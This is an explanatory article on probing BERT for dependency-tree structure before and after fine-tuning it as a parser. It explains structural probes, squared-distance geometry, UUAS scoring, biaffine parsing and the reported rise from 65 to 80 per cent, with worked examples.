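# Does Fine-Tuning Make BERT's Representations More Tree-Like? Probing the Model Before and After Training on Parses

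## Parse trees, BERT and the question being asked

A parse tree is a diagram of a sentence's grammar. The language model BERT turns each word of a sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers, and nobody designed those vectors to hold a tree. A probe is a small model trained to read a property, here the parse tree, out of another model's vectors. After researchers train BERT to parse sentences, a simple probe recovers more of each sentence's tree from BERT's vectors than it did before. In *75 Languages, 1 Model*, Kondratyuk and Straka (2019) report that the share of the trees' links recovered rose from 65.48 to 79.67 per cent on a set of English web texts. The question is whether this rise means that the vectors have become more tree-like.

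### Trees and treebanks

Linguists draw the structure of a sentence in two main ways. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Dependency Parsing*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, use the sentence "I prefer the morning flight through Denver" to show both. A dependency tree links words directly to words. One word, usually the main verb, is the root, and every other word hangs from exactly one word, its head:

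```
prefer
├── I
└── flight
    ├── the
    ├── morning
    └── Denver
        └── through
```

Six links join the seven words. In a full parse each link also has a label ("I" is the subject of "prefer", "flight" its object), but much of the probing work ignores labels and directions and counts only how many of the correct pairs the probe has joined. The number of links on the path between two words is their tree distance, which often differs from their distance in the sentence. "Prefer" and "Denver" are five places apart in the sentence but two links apart in the tree. "Flight" and "through" are also two links apart, although they are neighbours in the sentence.

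A constituency tree groups words into nested phrases instead. In brackets, the same sentence looks like this:

```
[ I ] [ prefer [ the [ [ morning flight ] [ through Denver ] ] ] ]
```

In "prefer the morning flight through Denver", "morning flight" is a unit and so is "through Denver". The two combine, "the" joins them to make a noun phrase, and "prefer" takes that whole phrase as its object. Studies of BERT tend to use dependency trees, which suit the model because they have one node per word. It is easy to get one vector per word out of BERT, whereas a phrase like "morning flight" has no vector of its own.

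The same words in the same order can have more than one parse tree. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing*, illustrate this with Groucho Marx's line about having shot an elephant in his pajamas. The phrase "in my pajamas" can attach to "shot", meaning the hunter wore them, or to "elephant", meaning the elephant did. A parser has to infer which attachment is right, because the word order doesn't show it.

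People therefore have to supply the right answers, which they do in treebanks, collections of sentences with their parses. Typically a parser makes a first attempt and linguists correct it by hand. Two English treebanks matter most for the BERT studies. The Penn Treebank (PTB) originally held only constituency trees, and a program derives its dependency trees from them using rules for picking the head of each phrase. Such a program never produces crossing links, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, so it gets sentences wrong when they need those links. The English Web Treebank (EWT) belongs to Universal Dependencies, a community project that annotates many languages under one scheme. The project had reached 339 treebanks in 186 languages by November 2025, according to its *Download UD treebanks*.

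Any such tree is partly a matter of convention. Universal Dependencies makes "through" a dependent of "Denver", while other schemes make the preposition the head, and neither choice is a finding about English. This is a problem when researchers use the same treebank to train and evaluate a model, because the model can learn the annotators' conventions along with the grammar, and both raise a probe's score.

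### What BERT computes

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that comes in two English sizes, with 12 and 24 layers. The network splits text into word pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000, so a common word is one piece and a rare word is several. Each layer takes in one vector per piece and outputs a new one, which is 768 numbers long in the smaller model. The smaller model therefore produces twelve vectors for "Denver", one per layer, so a claim about tree structure in BERT must be about a particular layer. Parsing also needs one vector per word, but a BERT layer may produce several. Kondratyuk and Straka used the vector for each word's first piece, and found that using the last piece or pooling all the pieces worked no better or worse.

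The vectors are contextual, so the same word gets different vectors in different sentences. *Masked Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) reproduces a map of BERT's vectors for "die" in which the singular of "dice", the verb and the German article form separate clusters.

Information passes from one word to another only through attention heads. The smaller BERT has twelve in each layer, 144 in all. For each word piece, a head assigns a weight to every piece in the input and mixes information from those pieces in proportion to the weights. Since the weights connect pairs of words, one can try to read a rough dependency tree from them. Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, did so with one head in layer 2 and the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". They supplied the correct root and used a standard algorithm to find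 the tree with the greatest total weight. The resulting tree correctly joined each "the" to its noun and "keys" to "are". This example illustrates the method but doesn't show how often it works, since it covers only one sentence and one of the 144 heads.

BERT gets its weights from pretraining on raw text. The training program picks 15 per cent of the word pieces at random, replaces 80 per cent of those with a mask symbol and 10 per cent with a random piece, and leaves the remaining 10 per cent unchanged. It then adjusts the weights so that the last layer's vector at each picked position predicts the original piece. It also trains BERT to judge whether two passages were next to each other in the source. The text, about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, contains no parses. Universal Dependencies (2026) contains some 37 million tokens across all its languages, about one per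 cent as much.

The Stanford NLP Group's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a post on work by John Hewitt and Christopher Manning, gives the usual argument for why learning to fill in blanks might produce something like syntax. Its example is the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", which contains the string "the store was out of food" even though the chef is the one who has run out. A model that connects "was" with "chef" will make better guesses about the rest of the story. This makes it plausible that BERT picks up some syntax, but doesn't prove it.

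Jawahar and colleagues offer better evidence. They tried to rebuild BERT's vector for a whole sentence from vectors for its words, each combined with a code for the word's position, and compared several ways of assigning positions. From layer 5 upwards, positions in a constituency tree gave the closest fit. At layer 7, the mean squared error was 0.0179 with real trees, 0.0201 with left-to-right order and 0.0237 with random trees. The advantage over word order is modest, but it means BERT is already somewhat tree-like before it is trained on parses.

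### Fine-tuning a model and training a probe

Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained weights, using labelled examples of a particular task. The researcher adds a small output layer on top of BERT, runs a sentence through, and compares the output with the correct label. The training program uses the error to compute a gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to reduce the error. Devlin and colleagues update all the weights, including BERT's. According to Jurafsky and Martin, common practice is more cautious, and people often freeze the pretrained weights or update only the last few layers. The difference matters here because a layer produces exactly the same vectors as before if its weights and inputs stay fixed.

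In parsing, the labels are trees. The output layer that Kondratyuk and Straka used makes two versions of each word's vector, one for the word as a possible head and one for the word as a possible dependent. It scores every pairing and turns the scores into probabilities, and a separate algorithm then picks the best complete tree. For "through" in the Denver sentence, training raises the probability of "Denver" as head and lowers that of the other words. The gradient from these head choices runs back through the output layer into BERT. Kondratyuk and Straka kept BERT's weights fixed for the first pass through the data, then gave them a base learning rate one-twentieth that of the new layers, so training on the treebank changes the pretrained network in small steps.

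Training a probe can look like the same procedure, with the same sentences and the same trees. The difference is that the gradient stops at BERT's vectors. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, writes the original model as *f* and its vectors at layer *l* for an input *x* as *f<sub>l</sub>(x)*. The probe is a second function,

*g : f<sub>l</sub>(x) → z*,

where *z* is the property of interest, such as a tree. Training changes *g* and leaves *f* alone. Fine-tuning alters the vectors, and a probe only takes a reading of them. Even so, the reading depends on the probe and on its training data as well as on BERT, so a score of 80 means little until there is another score, obtained in the same way, to set beside it.

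A before-and-after study supplies that second score. The researchers fine-tune a copy of BERT on a treebank, freeze both models, train a fresh probe on the vectors of each, and compare the results on sentences held out from training. For the fine-tuned copy, they use the trees twice, first to shape the vectors and then to train the probe, so some rise in the score is expected. The size of the rise is more informative, as are the layers where it appears and whether anything besides the probe score changes with it.

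### Three meanings of "more tree-like"

Probe scores before and after fine-tuning most directly show whether the tree has become easier to extract, meaning that a probe of a given kind, trained on a given treebank, gets more of the links right. The Stanford NLP Group post cautions that such a result answers only whether the model encodes something "in a manner extractable by my probe". A flexible enough probe can also learn part of the task itself. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes extracted a good deal of information from networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. High probe scores should therefore be reported alongside baselines of this kind.

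A stronger claim, about geometry, is that the vectors themselves are arranged more like a tree, with words that are close in the tree also close in the vector space. The structural probe, which produced the 79.67 per cent, tests something between extraction and geometry. It measures distances between vectors, but only after learning a linear map that can discard most of what the vectors contain. Hewitt and Manning had a good reason for using this map, since BERT's vectors carry much besides syntax and the raw distances reflect all of it. But the map also means that the score can rise because a small part of the space matches the treebank better, while the overall arrangement has hardly changed. When Kondratyuk and Straka write of vectors "more closely resembling annotated dependency trees", they mean vectors after a linear transformation.

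Methods that train no probe are a better test of geometry because they cannot search for a subspace that happens to fit the trees. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) takes a set of items, computes how similar each pair is according to the vectors and again according to the trees, and correlates the two lists. Other researchers build trees directly from attention weights. *Perturbed Masking* (2020) scores each pair of words by how much hiding one changes the vector of the other, then passes the scores to a parsing algorithm.

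Extracting a parse tree from the model's vectors, or finding tree-like geometry in them, does not show whether the model uses the tree, meaning that its computation would change without it. Belinkov stresses that the probe and the model are trained separately, and that the vectors can encode a property the model does not use in its predictions. He cites an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where a linguistic property did not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict that property from the models' vectors.

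To find out whether a model uses the information about the tree in its vectors, a researcher has to intervene, editing the vectors to remove or alter that information and then observing how the output changes. The more interesting interventions involve a task that does not require producing a tree, such as choosing between "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". If editing the tree information changes that choice in the way grammar predicts, the model was relying on it. The same experiment on a BERT trained as a parser would reveal less, because its output is the tree and so must depend on that information. Tests of grammatical behaviour, which compare how a model rates an acceptable sentence and a nearly identical unacceptable one, are less direct evidence of use, because a model can get the verb right either by following the tree or by using a simpler rule that happens to agree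 with the tree on the test sentences.

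## How a structural probe reads a tree from word vectors

Kondratyuk and Straka's scores came from a structural probe, a method that Hewitt and Manning (2019) introduced in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. The method relies on the fact that the tree distances between all pairs of words in a sentence determine its parse tree, because the pairs at distance 1 are the tree's links. If the distances between BERT's vectors matched these tree distances, one could rebuild the tree from the vectors.

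Because BERT's vectors carry much besides syntax, Hewitt and Manning tested the weaker hypothesis that a single linear map for all sentences turns the vectors into points whose distances match the distances between words in the tree.

### The learned matrix

Take one layer of BERT and write *h<sub>i</sub>* for its vector for word *i*, averaging the vectors of the pieces if the word has several. The probe is a single matrix *B*. For the smaller BERT, *B* has 768 columns and up to 768 rows, and multiplying a word's vector by it gives a new vector, each entry of which is a weighted sum of the original 768 numbers. The probe's output for a pair of words is the squared distance between their new vectors:

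*d<sub>B</sub>(i, j)² = ‖B(h<sub>i</sub> − h<sub>j</sub>)‖²*

The double bars stand for ordinary length, so the right-hand side is a sum of squares. *B* can do little more than stretch the directions that carry syntax, shrink others and drop some altogether. The probe has no hidden layers, and it computes the distance between each pair of words from their two vectors alone.

Hewitt and Manning accept that a deep network would almost certainly parse better from the same vectors. They kept the probe simple to test the strict claim that every pair of words in a sentence is the right distance apart, not just that a parser could find the information.

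### Why the distance is squared

Squaring the distance looks like a technicality, but plain distance can't represent most trees. The sentence "The old dog barked" is enough to show why:

```
barked
└── dog
    ├── The
    └── old
```

If we ignore the direction of the links, this tree is a star with "dog" at the centre. The other three words are each one link from "dog" and two links from each other. Under plain distance, "The" and "barked" must be 2 apart and "dog" must be 1 from each, so "dog" must lie halfway between them. By the same reasoning, "dog" lies halfway between "The" and "old". But then "old" and "barked" are at the same point, when they should be 2 apart. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) uses a four-point star like this one to show that plain distance works only for chains, which are trees without branching.

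They also prove that squared distance works for every tree. Put the root at the origin. Give each link a direction of its own, at right angles to all the others, and place each word one unit from its head in that direction. "The old dog barked" has three links and so needs three dimensions:

| Word | Position | Links from the root |
|---|---|---|
| barked | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| dog | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
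| The | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| old | (1, 0, 1) | 2 |

The difference between "The" and "old" is (0, 1, −1), whose squared length is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, the correct tree distance. In general, two words *m* links apart are separated by *m* unit steps at right angles to one another, so by Pythagoras's theorem their squared distance is *m*.

Raising distances to any power below 2 fails for some trees. If three points are each 1 from a centre, at least one pair is no more than √3 (about 1.73) apart. As more points are added around the centre, the largest possible distance between the closest pair falls towards √2. The tree requires a value of 2 for every such pair, and √2 must be squared to give 2.

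Hewitt and Manning found by trial that squared distances gave better results, but left the reason open. Coenen and colleagues give a mathematical reason, but don't explain how BERT comes to have this geometry. A companion note from Google PAIR, the research group behind the paper, suggests one way it could arise. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so placing each word at its head's position plus a random step of length 1 would approximately produce the geometry. A network could do this one link at a time, without first working out the whole tree.

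BERT's actual geometry matches this only approximately. Coenen and colleagues applied Hewitt and Manning's matrix to layer 16 of the larger BERT and measured the squared lengths of the links, which should all be 1. The averages ranged from about 1.2 for some grammatical relations to 2.5 for others, such as the link between a passive verb and its auxiliary. Prepositions were unexpectedly close to the words they relate to. They suggest that this unevenness might reflect something non-syntactic, such as how far apart the words are in the sentence, or a tree in which some links are longer than others.

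### Training and scoring the probe

Training looks for the matrix that brings squared distances as close as possible to tree distances across a treebank:

*min<sub>B</sub> Σ<sub>s</sub> (1/|s|²) Σ<sub>i,j</sub> | d<sub>T</sub>(i, j) − d<sub>B</sub>(i, j)² |*

For each sentence *s*, the training loss adds up the absolute differences between the tree distance *d<sub>T</sub>* and the probe's squared distance over every pair of words. It then divides by the square of the sentence's length to keep long sentences from dominating. All pairs count equally, so the distance from "The" to "barked" matters as much as the distance from "The" to "dog". Hewitt and Manning trained on the Penn Treebank in batches of 20 sentences, for at most 40 passes through the data. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) count about 800,000 links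 in the training part of that treebank.

The trained probe produces a table of distances between words. To turn the table into a tree, a standard algorithm goes through the pairs of words from closest to farthest and links each pair unless the link would close a loop. The result is the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words with the smallest total distance. The main score is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the share of the treebank's links that also appear in this tree, excluding punctuation.

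Here are two invented sets of squared distances for "The old dog barked":

| Pair | Tree distance | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The – old | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| The – dog | 1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| The – barked | 2 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| old – dog | 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| old – barked | 2 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| dog – barked | 1 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

In Set 1 the algorithm joins "The" to "old" (0.9), "old" to "dog" (1.1) and "dog" to "barked" (1.2). All four words are now connected, so it stops. The tree has two of the three true links but lacks the one from "The" to "dog", so its UUAS is 67 per cent. Joining each word to the next one gives the same tree without using any vectors. In Set 2 the three shortest distances all involve "dog", so the algorithm recovers the whole tree.

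Set 2 nevertheless has the worse training loss, 0.39 against 0.28, because its links are all too long. The probe is trained to match distances but evaluated by UUAS, which depends only on the tree it recovers. Distances can be quite inaccurate and still give the right tree, as long as the true links are shorter than the alternatives, so BERT's uneven link lengths don't rule out a good UUAS.

For the same reason, a small change in distance can change UUAS a lot. If the distance between "The" and "dog" in Set 2 rose from 1.6 to 1.9, the algorithm would join "The" to "old" instead, and the score would fall by a third. Hewitt and Manning therefore also report a Spearman correlation, which measures, for each word, how closely the probe's ranking of the other words by distance matches the tree's. In the tree, "dog" is closest to "The", and "old" and "barked" are tied. "Dog" is also closest in Set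 2, where the correlation over the three other words is 0.87. In Set 1, "old" is closest, and the correlation is 0. Hewitt and Manning average these correlations over the sentences of each length, and then over lengths from 5 to 50 words.

In a long sentence, swapping two words in the ranking can hardly change the correlation but may still make a link in the tree wrong. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) found that UUAS fell more than the Spearman correlation in some of their fine-tuned models. They concluded that the part of the space that encodes syntax had changed very little.

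Ignoring the direction of links removes some, but not all, differences between annotation schemes. In "flight through Denver", Universal Dependencies and the Stanford scheme that Hewitt and Manning used both link "through" and "Denver", but in opposite directions. However, Universal Dependencies links "flight" to "Denver", while the Stanford scheme links it to "through", and this difference still affects UUAS.

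A separate depth probe recovers the missing link directions. It has its own matrix, and training fits the squared length of each transformed vector, *‖Bh<sub>i</sub>‖²*, to the word's depth, the number of links between it and the root. Of two linked words, the deeper one is the dependent. In the perpendicular construction above, the squared lengths of the four positions are 0, 1, 2 and 2, which equal their depths, so an ideal embedding would encode both distances and depths. The depth probe's simplest score is root accuracy, the share of sentences in which the word with the smallest predicted depth is the true root.

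### The original scores

Hewitt and Manning ran both probes on BERT and on ELMo, an earlier language model, without fine-tuning either. These are their results on the test section of the Penn Treebank:

| Vectors | UUAS | Spearman (distance) | Root accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of neighbouring words | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| The same, through an untrained network layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
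| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 |

The baselines put BERT's scores in context. Linking each word to the next in a chain already gets almost half the links right in English newspaper text. Vectors that carry no information about context or word order do much worse, which is good evidence that the probe can't learn to parse from whatever vectors it receives. The randomly initialised network scores a surprising 59.8. It is a recurrent layer with random weights on top of ELMo's word vectors, not an untrained BERT, but it shows that mixing in information from nearby words can raise the score even without training. Its trees were mostly chains with simple deviations. BERT-base scores 20 points higher than this network, which is a fairer measure of what pretraining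 contributed than its 31-point lead over the chain.

Root accuracy also needs careful interpretation, because a probe can find the root in 54.3 per cent of sentences using ELMo's word vectors without context. This is presumably because the root is usually a verb and the probe can learn which words tend to be verbs.

Hewitt and Manning also limited the number of rows in *B*, which sets how many dimensions the probe can use. The parsing score stopped rising beyond about 64 or 128 dimensions, although BERT-base vectors have 768 and BERT-large vectors have 1,024. An exact perpendicular copy of a tree with *n* words takes *n* − 1 dimensions, so 64 are enough for any sentence of up to 65 words. More strikingly, the same 64 or so directions work for the whole treebank. Coenen and colleagues trained a similar matrix to separate word senses and found signs that it uses different directions from the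 syntax probe. If so, the tree takes up a small part of each vector and leaves room for other information.

These scores are from 2019, but later work has reproduced them. Vigneaux and colleagues trained 64-dimensional probes on the Penn Treebank and got a best UUAS of 81.5 for BERT-base on the development section, between layers 7 and 8. None of the newer or larger models they tried did better. GPT-J, with six billion parameters, reached 78.3, and ModernBERT, a recent redesign of BERT, reached 76.2. A model pretrained on sentences with shuffled words scored 9.3, far below the chain of neighbours.

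Their breakdown by grammatical relation shows how much common links count toward the overall score. The phrase "the morning flight through Denver" contains four kinds of link in the Stanford scheme: article to noun, noun to noun, preposition to the word it modifies, and preposition to its object. Those four kinds make up 42 per cent of all links in the development section. Links from a main verb to the verb of an adverbial clause, such as one beginning with "because", make up less than 1 per cent, and the probe does very badly on them. BERT could therefore get much better at adverbial clauses without moving the UUAS by a full point. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, also find that probes favour words that are close together in the sentence, but that the probes still do far better than a baseline that uses only that closeness.

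### How the tree builds up across layers

Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) developed *Derivational Probing* to find out which parts of the tree become available first, which a single score for layer 7 doesn't show. They divide each tree into the main skeleton (the root verb and the words directly attached to it) and the structure inside each phrase. In "The concert caused a major stir", the skeleton links "caused" to "concert" and "stir", while the links from "The" to "concert" and from "a" and "major" to "stir" are inside phrases.

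For each layer *ℓ*, they trained a structural probe on a weighted average of all the layers up to *ℓ*, with weights learned along with the probe. They then computed the UUAS separately for the skeleton and for each phrase. Writing *S(ℓ)* for the score at layer *ℓ* and *L* for the last layer, they summarise the rise in a single number, the expected layer:

*E = Σ<sub>ℓ</sub> ℓ · [S(ℓ) − S(ℓ − 1)] / [S(L) − S(0)]*

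The expected layer is the average layer at which the score improves, weighted by the size of each improvement. If a score rose from 40 to 60 at layer 2, from 60 to 80 at layer 6 and nowhere else, the expected layer would be 4.

*Derivational Probing* used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, with trees from an automatic parser rather than a hand-checked treebank. In both sizes of BERT and all four sentence patterns tested, the skeleton had the highest expected layer, which means that phrases form before the links to the main verb. In "The old dog barked", "The" and "old" would join "dog" before "dog" joins "barked". In GPT-2, which reads only from left to right, the two kinds of structure emerge at about the same layers, according to an appendix to the paper.

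Someya and colleagues call BERT's pattern bottom-up, meaning that it works from phrases to clauses. BERT may instead be working from nearby words to distant ones, a description that fits nearly as well. The two are hard to tell apart in English because links inside a phrase tend to be short and links to the main verb tend to be longer. Vigneaux and colleagues found that deeper layers are better at recovering links between distant words, though they take their results as support for the bottom-up account.

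The same experiments include a test of verb agreement, with sentences like "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and a version with "avoids". BERT-base gave the correct version a higher probability in 984 of 1,000 cases, and BERT-large in 983. The skeleton tended to form too early in BERT-base's errors and late in BERT-large's. Someya and colleagues suggest that there is a best time for linking the main verb. The errors are only weak evidence for this, because there were just 16 and 17 of them and the timing differed in opposite directions between the two models.

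### Comparing BERT before and after fine-tuning

A before-and-after study fits a separate matrix *B* for the pretrained model and for its fine-tuned copy. It therefore compares the best readout that a linear map can get from each version of BERT.

A new probe trained on the fine-tuned model can find the tree even if fine-tuning has moved it to different directions in the space. If a probe kept the matrix learned from the pretrained model and did badly on the fine-tuned one, the tree might be gone or might only have moved.

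Because a new probe is trained after fine-tuning, some changes to the vectors don't affect its score. Suppose fine-tuning only multiplied every vector by the same invertible matrix *M*, rotating the space and stretching some directions more than others. The new probe could then be *BM*<sup>−1</sup>, which undoes the change and gives exactly the same distances, and so the same UUAS. A rise in the score beyond training noise therefore means that fine-tuning has done more than amplify directions that already encoded the tree. But if fine-tuning only amplified those directions until they dominated the raw distances between words, the vectors would be geometrically more tree-like and the probe's score would not change. Methods that work on raw vectors, such as representational similarity analysis, can detect this kind of change.

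The choice of layer also matters. In *On the Evolution of Syntactic Information Encoded by BERT's Contextualized Representations*, Pérez-Mayos, Carlini and colleagues (2021) followed BERT-base through fine-tuning on six tasks. They saved the model ten times in each of three passes through the data, repeated every run with five random seeds, and trained new probes on each saved copy. The saved copies show how the representations change during fine-tuning, and the spread between seeds shows how much of a change is noise. But they probed only layer 7, because Hewitt and Manning had found the most syntax there in the pretrained model. If fine-tuning makes the tree clearest at another layer, a comparison at layer 7 will miss part of the gain. Merchant and colleagues avoided this problem by probing layer by layer, and allowed their probe 512 dimensions.

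Such differences make scores from separate studies hard to compare. Kondratyuk and Straka's model scored 79.67 after fine-tuning, almost the same as Hewitt and Manning's BERT-base without fine-tuning, but Kondratyuk and Straka's was a multilingual BERT tested on web text under a different annotation scheme.

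## BERT before and after training as a parser

To turn BERT into a parser, Kondratyuk and Straka borrowed a scoring layer from Dozat and Manning's *Deep Biaffine Attention for Neural Dependency Parsing* (2016). The original parser ran a recurrent network over the sentence and attached 95.7 per cent of words in the Penn Treebank to the right head. Kondratyuk and Straka replaced the recurrent network with multilingual BERT. The scoring layer handles only two words at a time, so any information it needs from the rest of the sentence must come through BERT's vectors. This is a good reason to expect training on trees to change those vectors.

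### Scoring the possible heads

Write *r<sub>i</sub>* for the vector that reaches the scoring layer for word *i*. Two small networks turn it into two new vectors, *u<sub>i</sub>* for the word as a dependent and *v<sub>i</sub>* for the word as a head. The score for word *j* as the head of word *i* is

*s(i, j) = v<sub>j</sub>ᵀ W u<sub>i</sub> + v<sub>j</sub>ᵀ w*

Training sets the matrix *W* and the vector *w* along with the model's other parameters. The first term measures how well the two words go together as head and dependent. The second depends only on *j* and measures how likely that word is to have any dependents, so it can be higher for "prefer" than for "the".

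Dozat and Manning use two versions because a word's vector is used for several decisions, such as finding the word's head, finding its dependents and choosing labels. Each small network can drop what its own decision doesn't need. Two versions also let the score depend on which word is the head. "Denver" as the head of "through" can score differently from the reverse, whereas the distance between two vectors is the same in both directions.

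A softmax then turns each word's scores into probabilities:

*P(j | i) = exp s(i, j) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp s(i, k)*

The sum runs over every candidate head, including an artificial root symbol to which the main verb attaches. The loss for the word, its cross-entropy, is −log *P* for the correct head. Here is "through" in "I prefer the morning flight through Denver", with invented scores:

| Candidate head | Links from "through" | Score | Probability | Gradient |
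|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denver (correct) | 1 | 3 | 0.59 | −0.41 |
| flight | 2 | 2 | 0.22 | +0.22 |
| prefer | 3 | 1 | 0.08 | +0.08 |
| the | 3 | 0 | 0.03 | +0.03 |
| morning | 3 | 0 | 0.03 | +0.03 |
| I | 4 | 0 | 0.03 | +0.03 |
| root symbol | 4 | 0 | 0.03 | +0.03 |

The loss is 0.53. Training moves each score against its gradient, so it raises the score of "Denver" and lowers the others. It lowers "flight" the most because "flight" is the highest-scoring wrong candidate. These corrections pass back through the small networks and the words' vectors to BERT's weights. A second scoring layer of similar design learns to label each link.

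*Working Hard or Hardly Working* (2019), which builds on the same parser, describes this training as greedy. Each word has its own loss, and nothing checks that the heads chosen for different words form a tree, so sometimes they don't. For example, if the parser picks "Denver" as the head of "through" and "through" as the head of "Denver", the two words form a loop with no path to the root.

At test time the parser therefore runs the Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm, which finds the tree with the highest total score. The algorithm starts with every word's best head. If these links form a loop, it treats the loop as one unit and breaks it where the total score falls least. Suppose "through" and "Denver" form a loop whose links both score 3, while "flight" scores 2.5 as the head of "Denver" and 2 as the head of "through". Attaching "Denver" to "flight" and "through" to "Denver" gives 5.5, while attaching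 "through" to "flight" and "Denver" to "through" gives 5, so the algorithm chooses the first. The algorithm has no learned weights and sends no gradient to BERT.

### What the loss leaves open

If "flight" and "I" swapped scores in the table, the loss for "through" would still be 0.53, even though "flight" is two links away and "I" is four. The parser's loss depends only on how the correct head's score compares with the other words' scores, whereas the structural probe's loss depends on the distance between every pair of words. A parser can therefore become perfect without being trained to make distances match path lengths, so its training does not guarantee a higher probe score.

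An artificial example shows that a parser can recover a tree without error from vectors that contain no path lengths. Every position in a sentence has its own code, a direction at right angles to all the others. Each word's vector holds two codes in separate compartments, one for its own position and one for its head's. A biaffine parser can read the tree from these vectors because the dependent version of a word's vector can keep the head's code, and the head version can keep the word's own code. The two versions then match only when a dependent is paired with its correct head.

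A linear map can still recover the tree from them. Let the map add each word's own code to half of its head's code. In "The old dog barked", the squared distances are then 1.5 for each of the three true links, 2 for "The" and "old", which share a head, and 2.5 for the remaining two pairs. The true links are the shortest, so the minimum spanning tree is correct and the UUAS is 100 per cent. This works for sentences of any length, but two words ten links apart are also at a squared distance of only 2.5. (The probe's own training fits all the distances at once, so it might settle on a different map.)

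Parser training is therefore more likely to raise UUAS than the Spearman correlation, which is the stricter test of tree-like geometry. In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) trained the same kind of matrix on multilingual BERT's vectors in nine languages, once with the usual distance loss and once with a parser's loss, which falls to zero as soon as the shortest tree is the correct one. The parser's loss gave a higher UUAS in seven languages, by 11.1 points in English, but the distance loss gave a higher Spearman correlation in all nine. Kondratyuk and Straka report only UUAS.

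### The rise from 65 to 80

Kondratyuk and Straka's main system, UDify, learns from all the available Universal Dependencies training sets at once. For the probe test they used a narrower model, multilingual BERT fine-tuned on the English Web Treebank alone, which has about 12,500 training sentences. They extracted BERT from this parser and trained a structural probe on it with Hewitt and Manning's default settings. They did the same with unmodified BERT, and scored both on the treebank's test set:

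| Model | UUAS | Links missed |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified multilingual BERT | 65.48 | 34.52 |
| Fine-tuned on EWT | 79.67 | 20.33 |

The gain is 14.19 points. Kondratyuk and Straka describe it as a 41 per cent reduction in error, which is the gain divided by the percentage of links originally missed (14.19 / 34.52 = 0.411).

Noise in training the probe is unlikely to explain a gain of this size. In *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020) ran structural probes on the same model in 11 languages. They trained each probe three times, and the UUAS for English varied by no more than two points. But fine-tuning adds its own noise, because a different random seed produces a different fine-tuned BERT. Kondratyuk and Straka give one score per model and report no spread across runs in either the main text or the appendix.

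The bigger puzzle is the starting score. Chi and colleagues probed the same unmodified model on the same treebank and got 80.1:

| Vectors probed on EWT | UUAS |
|---|---|
| Chain of neighbouring words | 41.5 |
| Multilingual BERT with its attention layers reset to random weights | 57.4 |
| Unmodified, Kondratyuk and Straka | 65.48 |
| Fine-tuned, Kondratyuk and Straka | 79.67 |
| Unmodified, Chi and colleagues | 80.1 |

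If 65.48 were the best score for pretrained BERT, pretraining would add only eight points over a network with random attention layers, but by the other measurement it adds almost 23. The fine-tuned model scores no higher than Chi and colleagues achieved without fine-tuning.

The most likely explanation is the choice of layer. Chi and colleagues found the tree most clearly in layers 7 and 8, while Kondratyuk and Straka don't say which layer they probed, even in the appendix. If it was the last one, 65.48 is less surprising. Fine-tuning might then have carried a tree that was already clear in the middle layers up to the last one, without improving on BERT's best layer.

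The design of UDify makes this plausible. Its parser receives a learned weighted mix of all twelve layers, and after training, the weights were highest for the last three layers and low for the middle ones. Training on parses would therefore act mostly on the upper layers.

Other details of the set-up could matter, such as the size of the probe or how it combines word pieces. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) reports peak scores of only 56 to 67 on EWT's validation section for 13 recent language models. GPT-J and ModernBERT scored well above that range when Vigneaux and colleagues probed them on the Penn Treebank. The two studies used different models as well as different methods, so we can't attribute the gap to set-up alone, but it is a reason not to read much into a single score.

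If the two probes shared a set-up, the 14-point gain is still good evidence that the tree became easier to extract from whichever layer or layers the probes read. It doesn't show whether fine-tuned BERT at its best layer beats unmodified BERT at its best layer. Testing that requires layer-by-layer probing like that of Merchant and colleagues.

The 65.48 also can't be compared directly with the 79.8 that Hewitt and Manning reported for layer 7 of BERT-base, because the model, text and annotation scheme differ, and the layer may too. Multilingual BERT's score of 80.1 rules out the idea that it encodes much less English syntax than BERT-base. Even 79.8 and 80.1 aren't on quite the same scale. A chain of neighbouring words gets 48.9 on the Penn Treebank and 41.5 on EWT, so BERT's lead over the chain is about 31 points on the first and 39 on the second.

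The test has further limits. It covers one model and one language, and because the same treebank supplied the trees for fine-tuning and for the probe, some of the gain may come from learning EWT's conventions. (Conventions aren't the whole story, since Pérez-Mayos and colleagues also saw gains when the parser and the probe used different treebanks.)

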